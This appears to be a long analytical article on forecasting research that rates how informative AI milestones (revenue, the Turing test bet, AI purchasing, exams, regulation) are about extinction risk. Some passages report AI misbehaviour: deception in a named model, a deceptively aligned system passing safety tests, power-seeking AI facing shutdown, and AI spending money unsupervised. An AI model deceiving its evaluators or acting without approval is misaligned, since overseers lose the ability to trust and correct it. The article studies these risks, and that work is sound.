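The work of Chen and colleagues may be the closest thing to a breakthrough in 2026. Their AI agents tried to correct ten known failures in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods did better than the people's, and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained on, to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

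But the agents worked on failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where a person may not notice an automated researcher's mistake. The agents' work could help a system meet the third condition for an aligned AGI, since they train models to do better on safety tests. It helps less with the fourth, because a deceptively aligned system might also get excellent results on those tests.

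### OpenAI's superalignment goal

One question about success did get careful ratings, but only from superforecasters. It came from forecasting platforms and concerns OpenAI's goal, announced on 5 July 2023, of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The question resolves as yes if OpenAI publishes a statement before 30 June 2027 that it has met the goal or has "very high confidence" that it has solved those challenges.

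It scored 0.28%, the highest of the ten platform questions. This was slightly higher than four of the 13 interview questions that superforecasters rated, and close to their 0.37% for "no aligned AGI". A low score makes sense for a skeptic, who sees little risk that a breakthrough could remove and may think this one unlikely.

The criteria also make the event less informative than achieving the goal would be. OpenAI had said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities, but the question requires only that the company make the announcement, even if nobody else believes it. The fourth condition for an aligned AGI instead requires that outside researchers be convinced, and the developer's own opinion doesn't count.

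OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The team had planned partly to build AI systems that could do alignment research, and Chen and colleagues pursue the same idea in their project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The deception in GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI was still far from its goal in September 2026, nine months before the question's deadline.

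## Capability and investment milestones

Five of the rated questions are about whether AI will become more capable or bring in more money, and none of them mentions harm or alignment. They cover deep learning revenue, a bet on the Turing test, AI that buys things on its own, AI that does the work of top executives or speeds up research, and an exam in which a machine competes with graduate students. The superforecasters scored revenue at 1.68% and the other four below 0.3%. The experts scored the exam at 4.19% and the other four between 0.15% and 1.12%.

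### Deep learning revenue

The interviewee who imagined heavy AI spending combined with hard alignment also proposed an earlier event, in which revenue from deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, doubles every two years. The final question in McCaslin and colleagues resolves as yes if at least one of four market research companies reports that this revenue at least doubled over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030. The companies are Fortune Business Insights, Allied Market Research, Grand View Research and "BBC Research", presumably a misspelling of BCC Research.

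Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year, or roughly 11-fold over seven years. The superforecasters thought this 33% likely and the experts 17%. The superforecasters gave the higher probability on only four of the 13 questions both groups rated, including this one. They would also have changed their forecasts more, with an average relative risk of 2.5 against the experts' 1.2.

The superforecasters' score is a little suspicious. In the quick filtering round, all of them who rated the question gave answers that scored zero. Two months later, in the main survey, their answers gave it the second-highest average score of any 2030 question. But their average standardised score for it was slightly below zero, so one or two people probably account for most of the 1.68%.

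Traders in Manifold's conditional market put the probability of extinction at 8% if revenue doubles on schedule and 4% if it doesn't, which implies an overall forecast between 4% and 8%. Their extinction forecasts conditional on whether a power-seeking AI is shut down are 45% and 13%, which imply an overall forecast above 13%, so the two pairs of forecasts are inconsistent.

### Who has to certify the growth

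Three of the four named companies have published forecasts for the deep learning market: Grand View Research, Fortune Business Insights (*Deep Learning Market Size, Share, Growth and Global Industry Analysis*), and Allied Market Research (*Deep Learning Market Statistics, 2032*).

| Company | Forecast size of the market | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fortune Business Insights | $342 billion in 2034 | 27.8% from 2026 | 63% |
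| Grand View Research | $527 billion in 2030 | 31.8% from 2025 | 74% |
| Allied Market Research | $406 billion in 2032 | 37.8% from 2023 | 90% |
| Needed for a yes | – | 41.4% | 100% |

None of these forecasts has revenue doubling every two years, though recent growth comes closer to that rate. Fortune's figures rise by 40% between 2025 and 2026, from $34 billion to $48 billion. An earlier edition of Grand View Research's report gave the same total for 2030 as the later one, but assumed growth of 33.5% a year from 2023. Working backwards from that total at each edition's growth rate gives a market of about $70 billion in 2023 and $132 billion in 2025, an increase of 90%.

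Other estimates show much faster growth. Gartner (2026), a research company that isn't on the question's list, expects spending on AI models and platforms to rise by 63% in 2026, from $39 billion to $64 billion, and spending on generative models alone to rise by 117%. Gartner's category covers only models and platforms, yet it is larger than Fortune's whole deep learning market, which includes chips. Fortune must therefore be measuring something much narrower than most people mean by deep learning revenue.

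Some of the figures are also old. In December 2025, EIN Presswire's *Deep Learning Market Growth to Top USD 406 Billion by 2032* (2025) still started from a 2022 market value of $16.9 billion, the same figure as Allied's.

The question could resolve as no even during an enormous commercial boom if the certifying companies define the market narrowly or update their estimates slowly. It could also resolve as yes simply because one of them widened its definition between editions. A skeptic who planned to lower their forecast after a "no" should first check what AI companies earned.

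### The Turing test bet

The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor also depends on a single organisation's announcement. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is the computer. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet that a machine would pass by 2029, and Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would. Kurzweil (2002) explains in *A wager on the Turing test* that this was to be the first long-term bet run by the Long Now Foundation, with the proceeds going to charity.

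Under the rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours each, a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. A full session has at least three trials. The study's question resolves as yes only if the foundation declares Kurzweil the winner.

Superforecasters gave a Kurzweil victory a 43% chance and experts gave it 57%, but the outcome would have changed their extinction forecasts very little. The average relative risks were 1.1 for superforecasters and 0.8 for experts, and the scores were 0.27% and 0.15% respectively. The experts' 0.8 means they would have been slightly less worried after a Kurzweil victory, which is hard to explain and may be noise, since it comes from only five raters.

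The bet is still open. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gives Kurzweil an 85% chance, and Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gives him 60%. A participant in Manifold's *AGI When?* market thinks Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules, because nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The judges might also recognise the machine because it is too clever, or one of the two men might concede before any test takes place.

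Kapor could therefore win even if AI had far surpassed the people in the test. Researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a University of Cambridge centre for AI research. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI, and he wants to replace it with a new version. Both groups' low scores for the bet have held up well.

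### AI that buys things

The purchasing question comes from an interviewee who imagined AI systems buying goods and services on their own, such as flights or a company's stock, at a rate of more than $1 million a year. The question writers set much higher thresholds. At least one of these things must happen by 2030:

1. A top executive of a manufacturer, retailer or wholesaler with at least $500 million in annual revenue says that AI performs at least 40% of its purchasing autonomously.
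2. A representative survey of chief executives finds that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, complete an average of 10% of their purchasing through AI without direct human involvement.
3. AI products designed to make complex, novel purchasing decisions autonomously reach $10 billion in revenue or one million users.

This was one of the two low-ranked questions that FRI picked at random to check its filter. The superforecasters agreed with the filter and gave it 0.02%, their lowest score among the 13 interview questions they rated. The experts gave it 0.98%, their second-highest score for 2030. The experts also gave the event a higher probability than the superforecasters did (54% versus 35%) and a higher average relative risk (1.6 versus 1.0).

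People who worry about AI systems with aims of their own have more reason than skeptics to care about purchasing by AI. A system that can spend money without approval can rent computing power or pay people to do things for it, and companies that allow this have become used to letting AI act unsupervised. A skeptic may see such purchasing as ordinary automation, since supermarkets have used software to reorder stock for decades.

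But the experts may disagree with the skeptics less than it seems. A single expert with the group's average answers would score 10.6%, more than ten times the real average. The middle half of the experts' answers about 2030 gave a relative risk of only 1.0 to 1.2. Most likely, one of the four experts who rated the question would have raised their forecast a lot but thought the event unlikely, and the others would barely have changed theirs.

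The million-user route is the easiest to meet. In 2025, Amazon and OpenAI both introduced tools that can complete a purchase for a shopper. Whether such tools count depends on how much of the decision shoppers leave to them, because paying for shoes that someone has already chosen isn't a complex, novel decision. The routes based on companies' purchasing require an executive's statement or a survey, so they could remain unmet long after the practice became common.

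Metaculus forecasters are much more doubtful about a harder commercial test. They give a 12% chance that before 2030 an AI instructed to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months will succeed.

### AI executives and research productivity

The same interviewee's event for 2050 was meant to describe something like AGI. AI would either help to run a very large company or do scientific research by itself quickly enough to speed up progress. The finished question resolves as yes if either of these is true by 2050:

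1. At least three current or former top executives of S&P 500 companies say that AI autonomously performs 90% of the responsibilities of at least one top executive role at their company.
2. Research productivity rises above its 1930 level.

Research productivity here means growth in the economy's overall efficiency divided by the effective number of researchers. Elsewhere in their question set, McCaslin and colleagues say it has fallen by about 5% a year since 1930. At that rate, it is now at most a few per cent of its 1930 level, so AI would have to make the average researcher dozens of times more productive. If analysts counted AI systems, or the money spent on them, as extra researchers, even much faster scientific progress might not raise the ratio enough.

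Superforecasters thought the event 21% likely and experts 46%. Their average relative risks were close, at 1.3 and 1.2 respectively, and their scores were 0.26% and 1.12%. Strangely, the experts' relative risk was lower for AI that can run companies than for AI that buys things. But only four experts rated each question, not necessarily the same four, so this comparison isn't very reliable.

In 2026, AI carries out research projects, such as the study of alignment failures by agents that Chen and colleagues built. This is close to what the interviewee described but still far from the economy-wide change that the question requires. An executive would also have to hand nearly all of a top role to AI, and legal responsibility for a company's decisions may keep people in those jobs even after AI can do most of the work.

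Another interviewee's question about AI in research, which nobody rated carefully, is due in 2026. At least two of three things must be true:

- Reputable journals have published three review articles written solely by AI.
- Three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use.
- Most authors of leading papers in mechanical engineering say they couldn't do their current research without AI.

The condition on apps is probably the easiest to meet, if someone who only gives instructions doesn't count as an author. The last condition would require someone to run a survey.

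### Why the groups disagreed about the exam

The largest disagreement over any milestone concerns the exam in a Metaculus question on whether there will be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students, and everyone can use the internet. The answer is yes if the machine outscores at least two of the three students.

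The superforecasters and experts gave this similar probabilities, 53% and 60%. But the experts' score of 4.19% was 30 times the superforecasters' 0.14%, because the groups differed in how much the result would change their forecasts of extinction.

An expert with the group's average answers would raise their forecast from 17% to about 24% if the machine won and lower it to about 7% if it didn't. Two-thirds of the information this expert expects to gain comes from the possibility that the machine loses. If a machine still couldn't beat graduate students in 2040, AI would have developed much more slowly than expected, leaving more time to solve alignment and less time before 2100 for things to go wrong.

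The superforecasters' average relative risk was 1.0. As with the deception node, relative risk also shows how much more common an event is in futures that end in extinction than overall. A forecaster who sees no connection between the milestone and extinction would expect the machine to win the exam in 53% of the futures that end in extinction and in 53% of the others, so a win would not change their forecast of extinction.

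The table shows three invented skeptics who all start at 0.25% and think the machine has a 53% chance of winning.

| How the skeptic sees the milestone | Forecast if the machine wins | Forecast if it doesn't | Informativeness score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated to extinction | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Slightly raises the risk | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.3% |
| Extinction is impossible without it | 0.47% | 0% | 9.1% |

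A milestone can be uncertain without being informative about extinction. All three are about as uncertain as possible about the exam, but the first would learn a lot about AI from the result and nothing about extinction.

The question's 2040 date may explain why skeptics gave it little weight. A skeptic could believe that extinction would require very capable AI and also expect AI to reach that level this century. They would then learn from the question only whether this happened before 2040 or later, say in 2055, and they might think the risk depends on what people do with the technology, whenever it arrives. Some skeptics may also have been thinking of disasters that need less capable AI, such as an engineered pandemic.

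The experts' answers are harder to reconcile with each other, because they gave the exam and the Turing test bet nearly the same probability, but the exam scored 28 times as high. Solving hard problems is presumably better evidence of dangerous ability than passing for a human. The exam's later deadline probably matters too, because someone who expects rapid progress would learn more from AI's failure to reach this level by 2040 than by 2030.

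### Comparison with questions from forecasting platforms

FRI wanted to know whether its interviews produced better questions than those already on forecasting platforms. It collected 265 AI questions from these platforms, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, and had the superforecasters rate ten of the most popular. The experts rated only the bet and the exam.

| Platform question | Deadline | Superforecasters' score |
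|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment | 2027 | 0.28% |
| Kurzweil wins the Turing test bet | 2030 | 0.27% |
| Emulating a human brain is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | 2060 | 0.23% |
| A machine outscores graduate students | 2040 | 0.14% |
| The United States limits computing capacity | 2050 | 0.13% |
| Americans consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change | 2028 | 0.12% |
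| AI answers hard questions about whole novels | 2030 | 0.05% |
| The RoboCup organisation says robots have met its ultimate football goal | 2050 | 0.02% |
| AI makes a high-quality film from a prompt | 2028 | 0.00% |
| A large language model beats a top grandmaster at chess | 2028 | 0.00% |

For dates up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that the difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

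The ratio for 2030 would still be about seven without the question on administrative disempowerment, where the superforecasters' score was unusually high. The later ratio, however, would fall by more than half without the mass-deaths question.

McCaslin and colleagues raise a fair objection to their own comparison. Nobody chose the platform questions for what they would reveal about extinction. People forecast on platforms because a question is interesting or important in itself, so a method designed to find informative questions ought to do better. Of the five leading questions on Metaculus in July 2024, McCaslin and colleagues thought only one was interesting mainly as a sign of something else. This was the question of when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard a year later.

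The selection process also favoured the interview questions. Most of them had passed a filter based partly on the same superforecasters' quick scores, whereas FRI picked the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The two interview questions that FRI drew at random from the bottom half of its list, on purchasing and on failing institutions, averaged 0.14%, compared with 0.12% for the ten platform questions. This suggests, though from only two questions, that much of the advantage came from filtering. A similar filter might have found better questions among the other 255 on the platforms.

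The advantage also depends on who is rating. The experts scored the exam above nine of the 11 interview questions they rated.

The two sets differ in subject as well as score. FRI labelled every question with one or more of four topics and calculated each topic's share of the labels.

| Topic | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
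| Social, political and economic | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

Capabilities and investment are the largest topic in both the interview questions and the platform questions, but harms make up nearly three times as large a share of the interview questions as of the platform questions. A member of FRI's team compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platform questions and found that existing questions mostly or completely covered only two of them. One of the two was an AI accident that kills over 100 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

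McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly monitor capabilities and investment may overvalue them as warning signs. This fits the superforecasters' ratings better than the experts', since the experts gave the exam a high score. Governments might need to track capabilities for other reasons, such as deciding when safety rules should take effect.

### When a milestone passes and forecasts hardly move

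If a machine wins the exam in 2028 and the superforecasters don't change their forecasts of extinction, they would be consistent with what they said in 2023, when they expected the result to make almost no difference. It would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring the evidence, though a critic could still argue that they were wrong to see so little connection between the exam and extinction.

For the experts, much of the change should come before the exam. Metaculus now puts the machine's chance of success at 96%. If an expert with the group's average answers adopted this figure and kept the same forecasts for each result, their overall forecast of extinction would already rise:

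$$0.96\times 23.8\%+0.04\times 6.8\%\approx 23\%$$

The AI's win would then add less than one percentage point to the forecast. The question's informativeness score would also have fallen, from 6.0% in 2023 to 0.7%, because the exam's result would be much less uncertain. An expert whose forecast barely moved on the day of the exam might therefore have responded correctly to AI progress by updating gradually beforehand.

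If an expert's forecast stayed at 17% throughout, they might have received good news from elsewhere, such as evidence that capable models are easier to align than they had feared. Or they might have decided that winning an exam matters less than they thought in 2023. To tell which, FRI would have to ask the same people again for the chance of each milestone and for their forecasts of extinction with and without it.

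## Regulation, political attention and failing institutions

Four of the carefully rated questions are mainly about governments, public opinion or the health of institutions. They concern failing social institutions, an AI arms race, legal limits on computing capacity in the United States, and whether Americans worry more about AI than about climate change. The experts rated only the first two. None of the four scored above 0.4% with either group. A good part of this result comes from how FRI chose and worded the questions, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that both groups think politics has little bearing on whether AI causes extinction.

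### Charity, corruption and autocracy

FRI drew the question on failing institutions at random from the bottom half of its list, so a low score was expected. The question scored 0.26% among superforecasters and 0.25% among experts.

The interviewee had imagined that the most talented people, the top 1% or 0.1%, stop doing work that benefits others and live off them instead, as in very corrupt countries, while socially useful institutions collapse. In the question that McCaslin and colleagues made from this, at least one of three things must happen by 2050:

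1. The richest 1% of Americans give at least 40% less to charity than in 2022, as a share of their income or wealth.
2. The United States or the EU loses at least 10 points on the Corruption Perceptions Index, a 100-point scale on which higher scores mean less corruption.
3. The share of countries that are autocracies, or the share of the world's population living in them, rises by at least 40% from its 2022 level.

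The first could follow from a change in tax law. Half of the third is impossible, because V-Dem, the research project whose classification the question uses, put about 72% of the world's population in autocracies in 2022, and a 40% increase would take that above 100%. The corruption condition looks the easiest to meet, since the US score had already fallen from 69 in 2022 to 65 in 2024. None of the three has much to do with whether a government can regulate AI companies or respond to an accident.

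The raters also considered the question about failing institutions in 2050 without the earlier events that the same interviewee had proposed as possible steps toward it. By 2030, powerful AI systems would be wrecking institutions such as democracies, and people would respond inadequately or not care. By 2040, companies that rely on AI would be repeatedly causing damage on the scale of oil spills. Failing institutions in 2050 would then mean that society was losing its ability to correct mistakes just as AI was making serious ones. The careful ratings did not include a question closer to the interviewee's worry. That question requires both a very capable AI system and a decline in social institutions by 2030.

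Even so, the six experts' low score seems to reflect a real expectation that they would learn little from a general decline in charity, honest government and democracy, and not just bad luck. The score would have been higher if their average relative risk of 0.9 had hidden strong opinions in opposite directions. An expert who started at 17%, gave the event the group's average chance of 43% and scored 0.25% would move by only about two percentage points after either answer. In FRI's resampling simulation, the question scored below the experts' other later questions in every comparison.

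### Two arms races in one question

Another interviewee expected that a belief in winner-take-all competition would start an arms race in which nobody came out clearly ahead. The finished question resolves as yes if either of two races exists by 2030:

- Between governments: the United States and China each spend at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research and development over some two-year period, joint papers by their AI researchers become at most half as common as in 2022, and the smaller economy is at least 70% the size of the larger.
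- Between companies: private investment in AI reaches at least 0.5% of world output, and the second most valuable technology company is worth no more than 30% less than the first.

The condition on the size of the economies could decide whether the first race counts for reasons unrelated to AI. At market exchange rates, China's economy was close to 70% of the American one in 2022 but about 64% in 2024. The race wouldn't count if the yuan was weak, even if both governments were spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. For the second race, the two most valuable technology companies could be a chip maker and a phone maker that aren't competing to build advanced AI. Neither set of conditions measures whether anyone is skipping safety work to stay ahead, which is the main reason to fear a race.

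FRI's stand-ins for the experts had ranked this question second among the questions with early dates. The real experts gave it a 38% chance and an average relative risk of 1.1. Its score of 0.37% placed it fifth of the seven 2030 questions they rated. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which produced a score of 0.26%.

Averages like these are compatible with a strong opinion about one of the races. Suppose an expert's forecast of extinction starts at 17%, and the expert sees an 8% chance of a race between governments, which would double the forecast. The expert also sees a 30% chance of a race between companies alone, which would leave the forecast the same as if there were no race.

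| | Race between governments | Either race |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a yes | 8% | 38% |
| Forecast after a yes | 34% | 19.4% |
| Forecast after a no | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Informativeness score | 1.6% | 0.27% |

Adding the uninformative race cuts the score to a sixth of what it was. The combined question's chance and relative risk almost exactly match the experts' averages, yet a question about governments alone would have outscored every 2030 question they rated. Four expert ratings are too few to show whether any of the experts reasoned this way, but the low score doesn't rule it out.

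### Limits on computing and American opinion

The other two questions came from forecasting platforms. Superforecasters scored limits on computing at 0.13% and American opinion at 0.12%.

The computing question resolves as yes if, before 2050, any US federal, state or local government limits the amount of computer hardware or computing capacity available to a person, company or project. A county cap on the hardware in one data centre could be enough. A national law requiring safety tests before every large training run would not count, because the question covers only restrictions on the general amount of computing. A skeptic who expects strict regulation to make an enormous difference could therefore still learn almost nothing from the answer.

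The opinion question is whether the general US population will consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change by the end of 2028. Its creator on Manifold plans to decide this subjectively unless a relevant poll is available. The answer could also become yes just because Americans stopped worrying about climate change.

For a skeptic who starts with a 0.25% forecast of AI extinction and gives even odds to a limit on computing, a score of 0.13% means moving to about 0.28% or 0.22%, depending on whether the limit happens. That is a tiny change, but both political questions scored about as well as the average platform question.

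### Events without careful ratings

The experts often brought up politics. FRI labeled 29 of the 75 questions "social, political and economic", but few of them were among those rated carefully. The table shows some of the institutional events that were left out.

| Event an expert proposed | What the finished question requires |
|---|---|
| By 2040, the world hasn't adequately increased regulation in response to powerful AI | FRI never wrote the question |
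| By 2030, public debate and regulation have made no progress | Private AI investment above $500 billion and rising, while fewer than 70% of people in the median country surveyed say AI has mostly been bad for society |
| A major AI disaster leads the United States, China and others to coordinate | By 2050, a standards body that includes both countries and has leaders who understand existential risk |
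| By 2050, the United States and China cooperate little on transformative AI | Few joint research papers, plus a missing treaty, long-lasting chip restrictions or a 30% fall in trade |
| A new generation of researchers takes alignment seriously | By 2030, 80% of machine learning researchers under 35 agree that safety matters and that their colleagues care, and Congress mentions AI safety as often as the environment |
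| By 2040, governments run an AI "space race" | A US programme that receives at least 0.5% of federal spending over four years, and a later consensus among historians that there was a race |

Some of these questions would also have made poor tests. The question about a lack of progress on regulation doesn't mention regulation. The one about a space race can't resolve until 2060, when historians are to give their verdict.

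The missing question on inadequate regulation is the biggest gap. The expert had in mind rules for both alignment and resilience, perhaps enforced by trustworthy AI systems policing the others, like an "automated SEC" (the SEC regulates US financial markets). The question would have needed careful wording, because many people think regulation is already inadequate. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that almost all of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. If a forecaster gives inadequate regulation a 90% chance, learning that it has happened can raise a 17% forecast to no more than 18.9%. Most of the information would come from the unlikely news that regulation had become adequate.

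American policy in 2026 leaned toward voluntary measures. An executive order in June told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The paper calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement between the two countries.

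Trade in chips, by contrast, has become more restricted. By late November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, and it also halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Such restrictions would count toward the question on low cooperation only if they lasted more than ten years between 2030 and 2050, so the current ones don't count yet. The outlook for a standards body also depends on the United States and China. In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, the largest group of respondents thought a US–China agreement was the most likely catalyst for a binding agreement among many countries.

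### Politics in combination with danger

Institutions appear in two of the highest-scoring nodes. The superforecasters' top node requires a weak response to a million deaths, and the experts' second node requires an inattentive Congress. Both nodes combine a political failure with something dangerous. Experts often proposed such combinations. McCaslin and colleagues list ten alignment questions that combine different themes in a new way, and four of them include a political response.

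Pairing them makes sense because weak government may hardly matter if AI is easy to align, and hard alignment may be survivable with a strong government. Suppose an expert gives even odds to alignment being hard and, independently, to governments being weak. The expert puts extinction at 2% if alignment is easy, 14% if it is hard but governments are strong, and 50% if it is hard and governments are weak. The expert's overall estimate is therefore 17%. A question about governments alone would score 6.6%, and a question about whether both problems exist would score 25%.

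McCaslin and colleagues recognise that the high score of a combined question can't be divided between its parts. So the two top nodes don't prove that politics drives the ratings, though they make it hard to argue from the other questions that politics is irrelevant.

### Forecasts about policies

Researchers can estimate how much a policy matters by asking for two forecasts of the same outcome, one with the policy and one without it. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tried this in a two-day workshop in 2023. About 20 people took part, in teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters. They started from four scenarios for 2030, and the organisers had worked with experts to pick the developments most likely to lead to each. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus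 reported the medians.

| Outcome | Condition | If the condition holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The United States limits computing for AI training by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | The law restricts how agents can call on AI models | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve themselves | The law also bans the export of powerful models | 60% | 90% |

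The first row supports the view that a warning shot can lead to useful action. Will Aldred, who wrote the workshop's report and later asked FRI why experts expected so little protection from warning shots, describes this view as a recurring theme of the workshop. However, the bar for a "moderate catastrophe" was low. A disaster qualified if it prompted a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and participants thought such a disaster was 80% likely by 2030.

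The other two rows, on what policies might achieve, suggest that restrictions would help but leave self-improvement more likely than not. Participants gave the restriction on agents only a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027, and a 5% chance for that restriction combined with export controls. They gave a 16% chance that China would sign a treaty with the United States by 2030 requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs.

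A low informativeness score for a policy may mean only that forecasters don't expect anyone to adopt it, even if it would be effective. The restriction on agents, with a 7% chance of becoming law, has a score of 3.4% for the question of whether agents improve themselves. If its chance were 0.5%, the score would be 0.3%, although the law would still make self-improvement 23 percentage points less likely. A low probability can't explain the low scores for failing institutions and the arms race, which both groups thought fairly likely. It might explain the low score for limits on computing, but McCaslin and colleagues don't report a probability for that event.

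The workshop did not connect its policies to extinction. Its forecasts of self-improvement also have the same ambiguity as the warning shots. A government might restrict AI agents because they had already become alarming, and in that case the gap between 90% and 67% would understate how much the law helps.

Newer surveys have had more respondents but have mostly covered policy and catastrophe separately. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release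 because Anthropic had already released both models.

The written explanations in that survey are better evidence about institutions than the forecast. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some respondents expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less sure. This disagreement about institutions affects the forecasts of people on both sides.

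The survey also covered democratic decline but, unlike the question on failing institutions, treated it as a possible effect of AI. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The survey did not ask how much more likely a catastrophe would be if those democracies failed.

Policies are easier to judge against a narrower outcome than extinction. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a 2025 FRI study that also covered safeguards, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a test of virology troubleshooting. A safeguard that removed half of that increase would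 have a measurable benefit, but its effect on a forecast of extinction might be too small for anyone to estimate.

Political forecasts may also be less reliable than technical ones. The workshop's participants gave mandatory reporting of large training runs a 15% chance by 2026. President Biden ordered companies to report such runs in October 2023, only months after the workshop, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the difficulty of political forecasting matters more now because politics and geopolitics increasingly determine how AI will go. Its main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions from 2021 that was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics.

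So many institutional events went without careful ratings mainly because the ratings take up experts' time. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. If AI systems can learn to make conditional forecasts well, FRI could get ratings for all 75 questions, and for several versions of each, without using the experts' time.

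## How stable the rankings are

No gap between two nodes' average scores was statistically significant in either group. McCaslin and colleagues corrected their tests for the number of comparisons, which left nearly every p-value at 1, the highest possible. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the two nodes were equally informative. The gap closest to significance was between the experts' scores of 14.71% for "no aligned AGI" and 0.25% for failing institutions (p = 0.638).

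They used the Bonferroni correction, a strict method that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The experts' six later questions make 15 pairs, so the uncorrected p-value for this pair was probably about 0.04. That is still weak evidence for a nearly sixtyfold difference.

The tests found little because people in the same group disagreed widely. Every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. The middle half of the superforecasters' relative risks ran from 1 to 1.5 for both the 2030 questions and the later ones. Most of their answers were small updates or none, but a few very large ones raised the averages to 3.6 for the 2030 questions and 4.6 for the later ones.

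### One person's score of 25%

The superforecasters' average of 3.55% for administrative disempowerment includes the one rater who scored it at 25%. The other seven average:

$$\frac{8\times 3.55\%-25\%}{7}\approx 0.5\%$$

These seven thought the event far more likely than the outlier did (18% on average, against 0.5%), but their average relative risk was about 1. Three wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all, and one would have lowered theirs. The group's relative risk of 13 therefore comes almost entirely from the outlier's hundredfold increase.

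At 0.5%, the node would fall from first to fifth among the eight 2030 questions. A fairer comparison removes the top score from the other questions too. The highest individual score for extinction-level pathogens was 5.2%, and the other seven scores average 0.8%, which is still above the node's 0.5%.

The 25% score also depends heavily on the tiny probability this person gave the event. With their other answers unchanged, the score would have been 12% if they had put the event at 0.25%, and 59% if they had put it at 1%. Few people can reliably tell a 0.25% chance from a 1% chance, but the difference multiplies the score by about five.

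The same node's first place in the experts' ranking is less fragile. One expert was an outlier here too, who gave the event a 5% chance and would have tripled their forecast if it happened. If that expert started at 17%, their score would be 3.6%, and the other four experts would average about 0.7%.

McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the 25% was a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it was a genuine answer. They kept outliers because a lone rater may speak for a larger faction. That is a good reason, but the size of the faction remains unclear, since one person out of eight is statistically compatible with anything from under 1% of such forecasters to about half of them.

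### Three ways to rank the same answers

McCaslin and colleagues checked the averages against the standardized scores and the resampling simulation. The table gives each leading node's rank among the questions for the same period.

| Group and period | Node | By average | By standardized score | By resampling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters, 2030 (8 questions) | Administrative disempowerment | 1 | 3 | 1 |
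| | Deep learning revenue | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| | Extinction-level pathogens | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | Deception | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Superforecasters, later (7 questions) | Mass deaths, weak response | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| | Shutdown of a power-seeking AI | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | High investment, hard alignment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Experts, 2030 (7 questions) | Administrative disempowerment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | AI that buys things | 2 | 4 | 2 |
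| Experts, later (6 questions) | No aligned AGI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | High investment, hard alignment | 2 | 4 | 2 |
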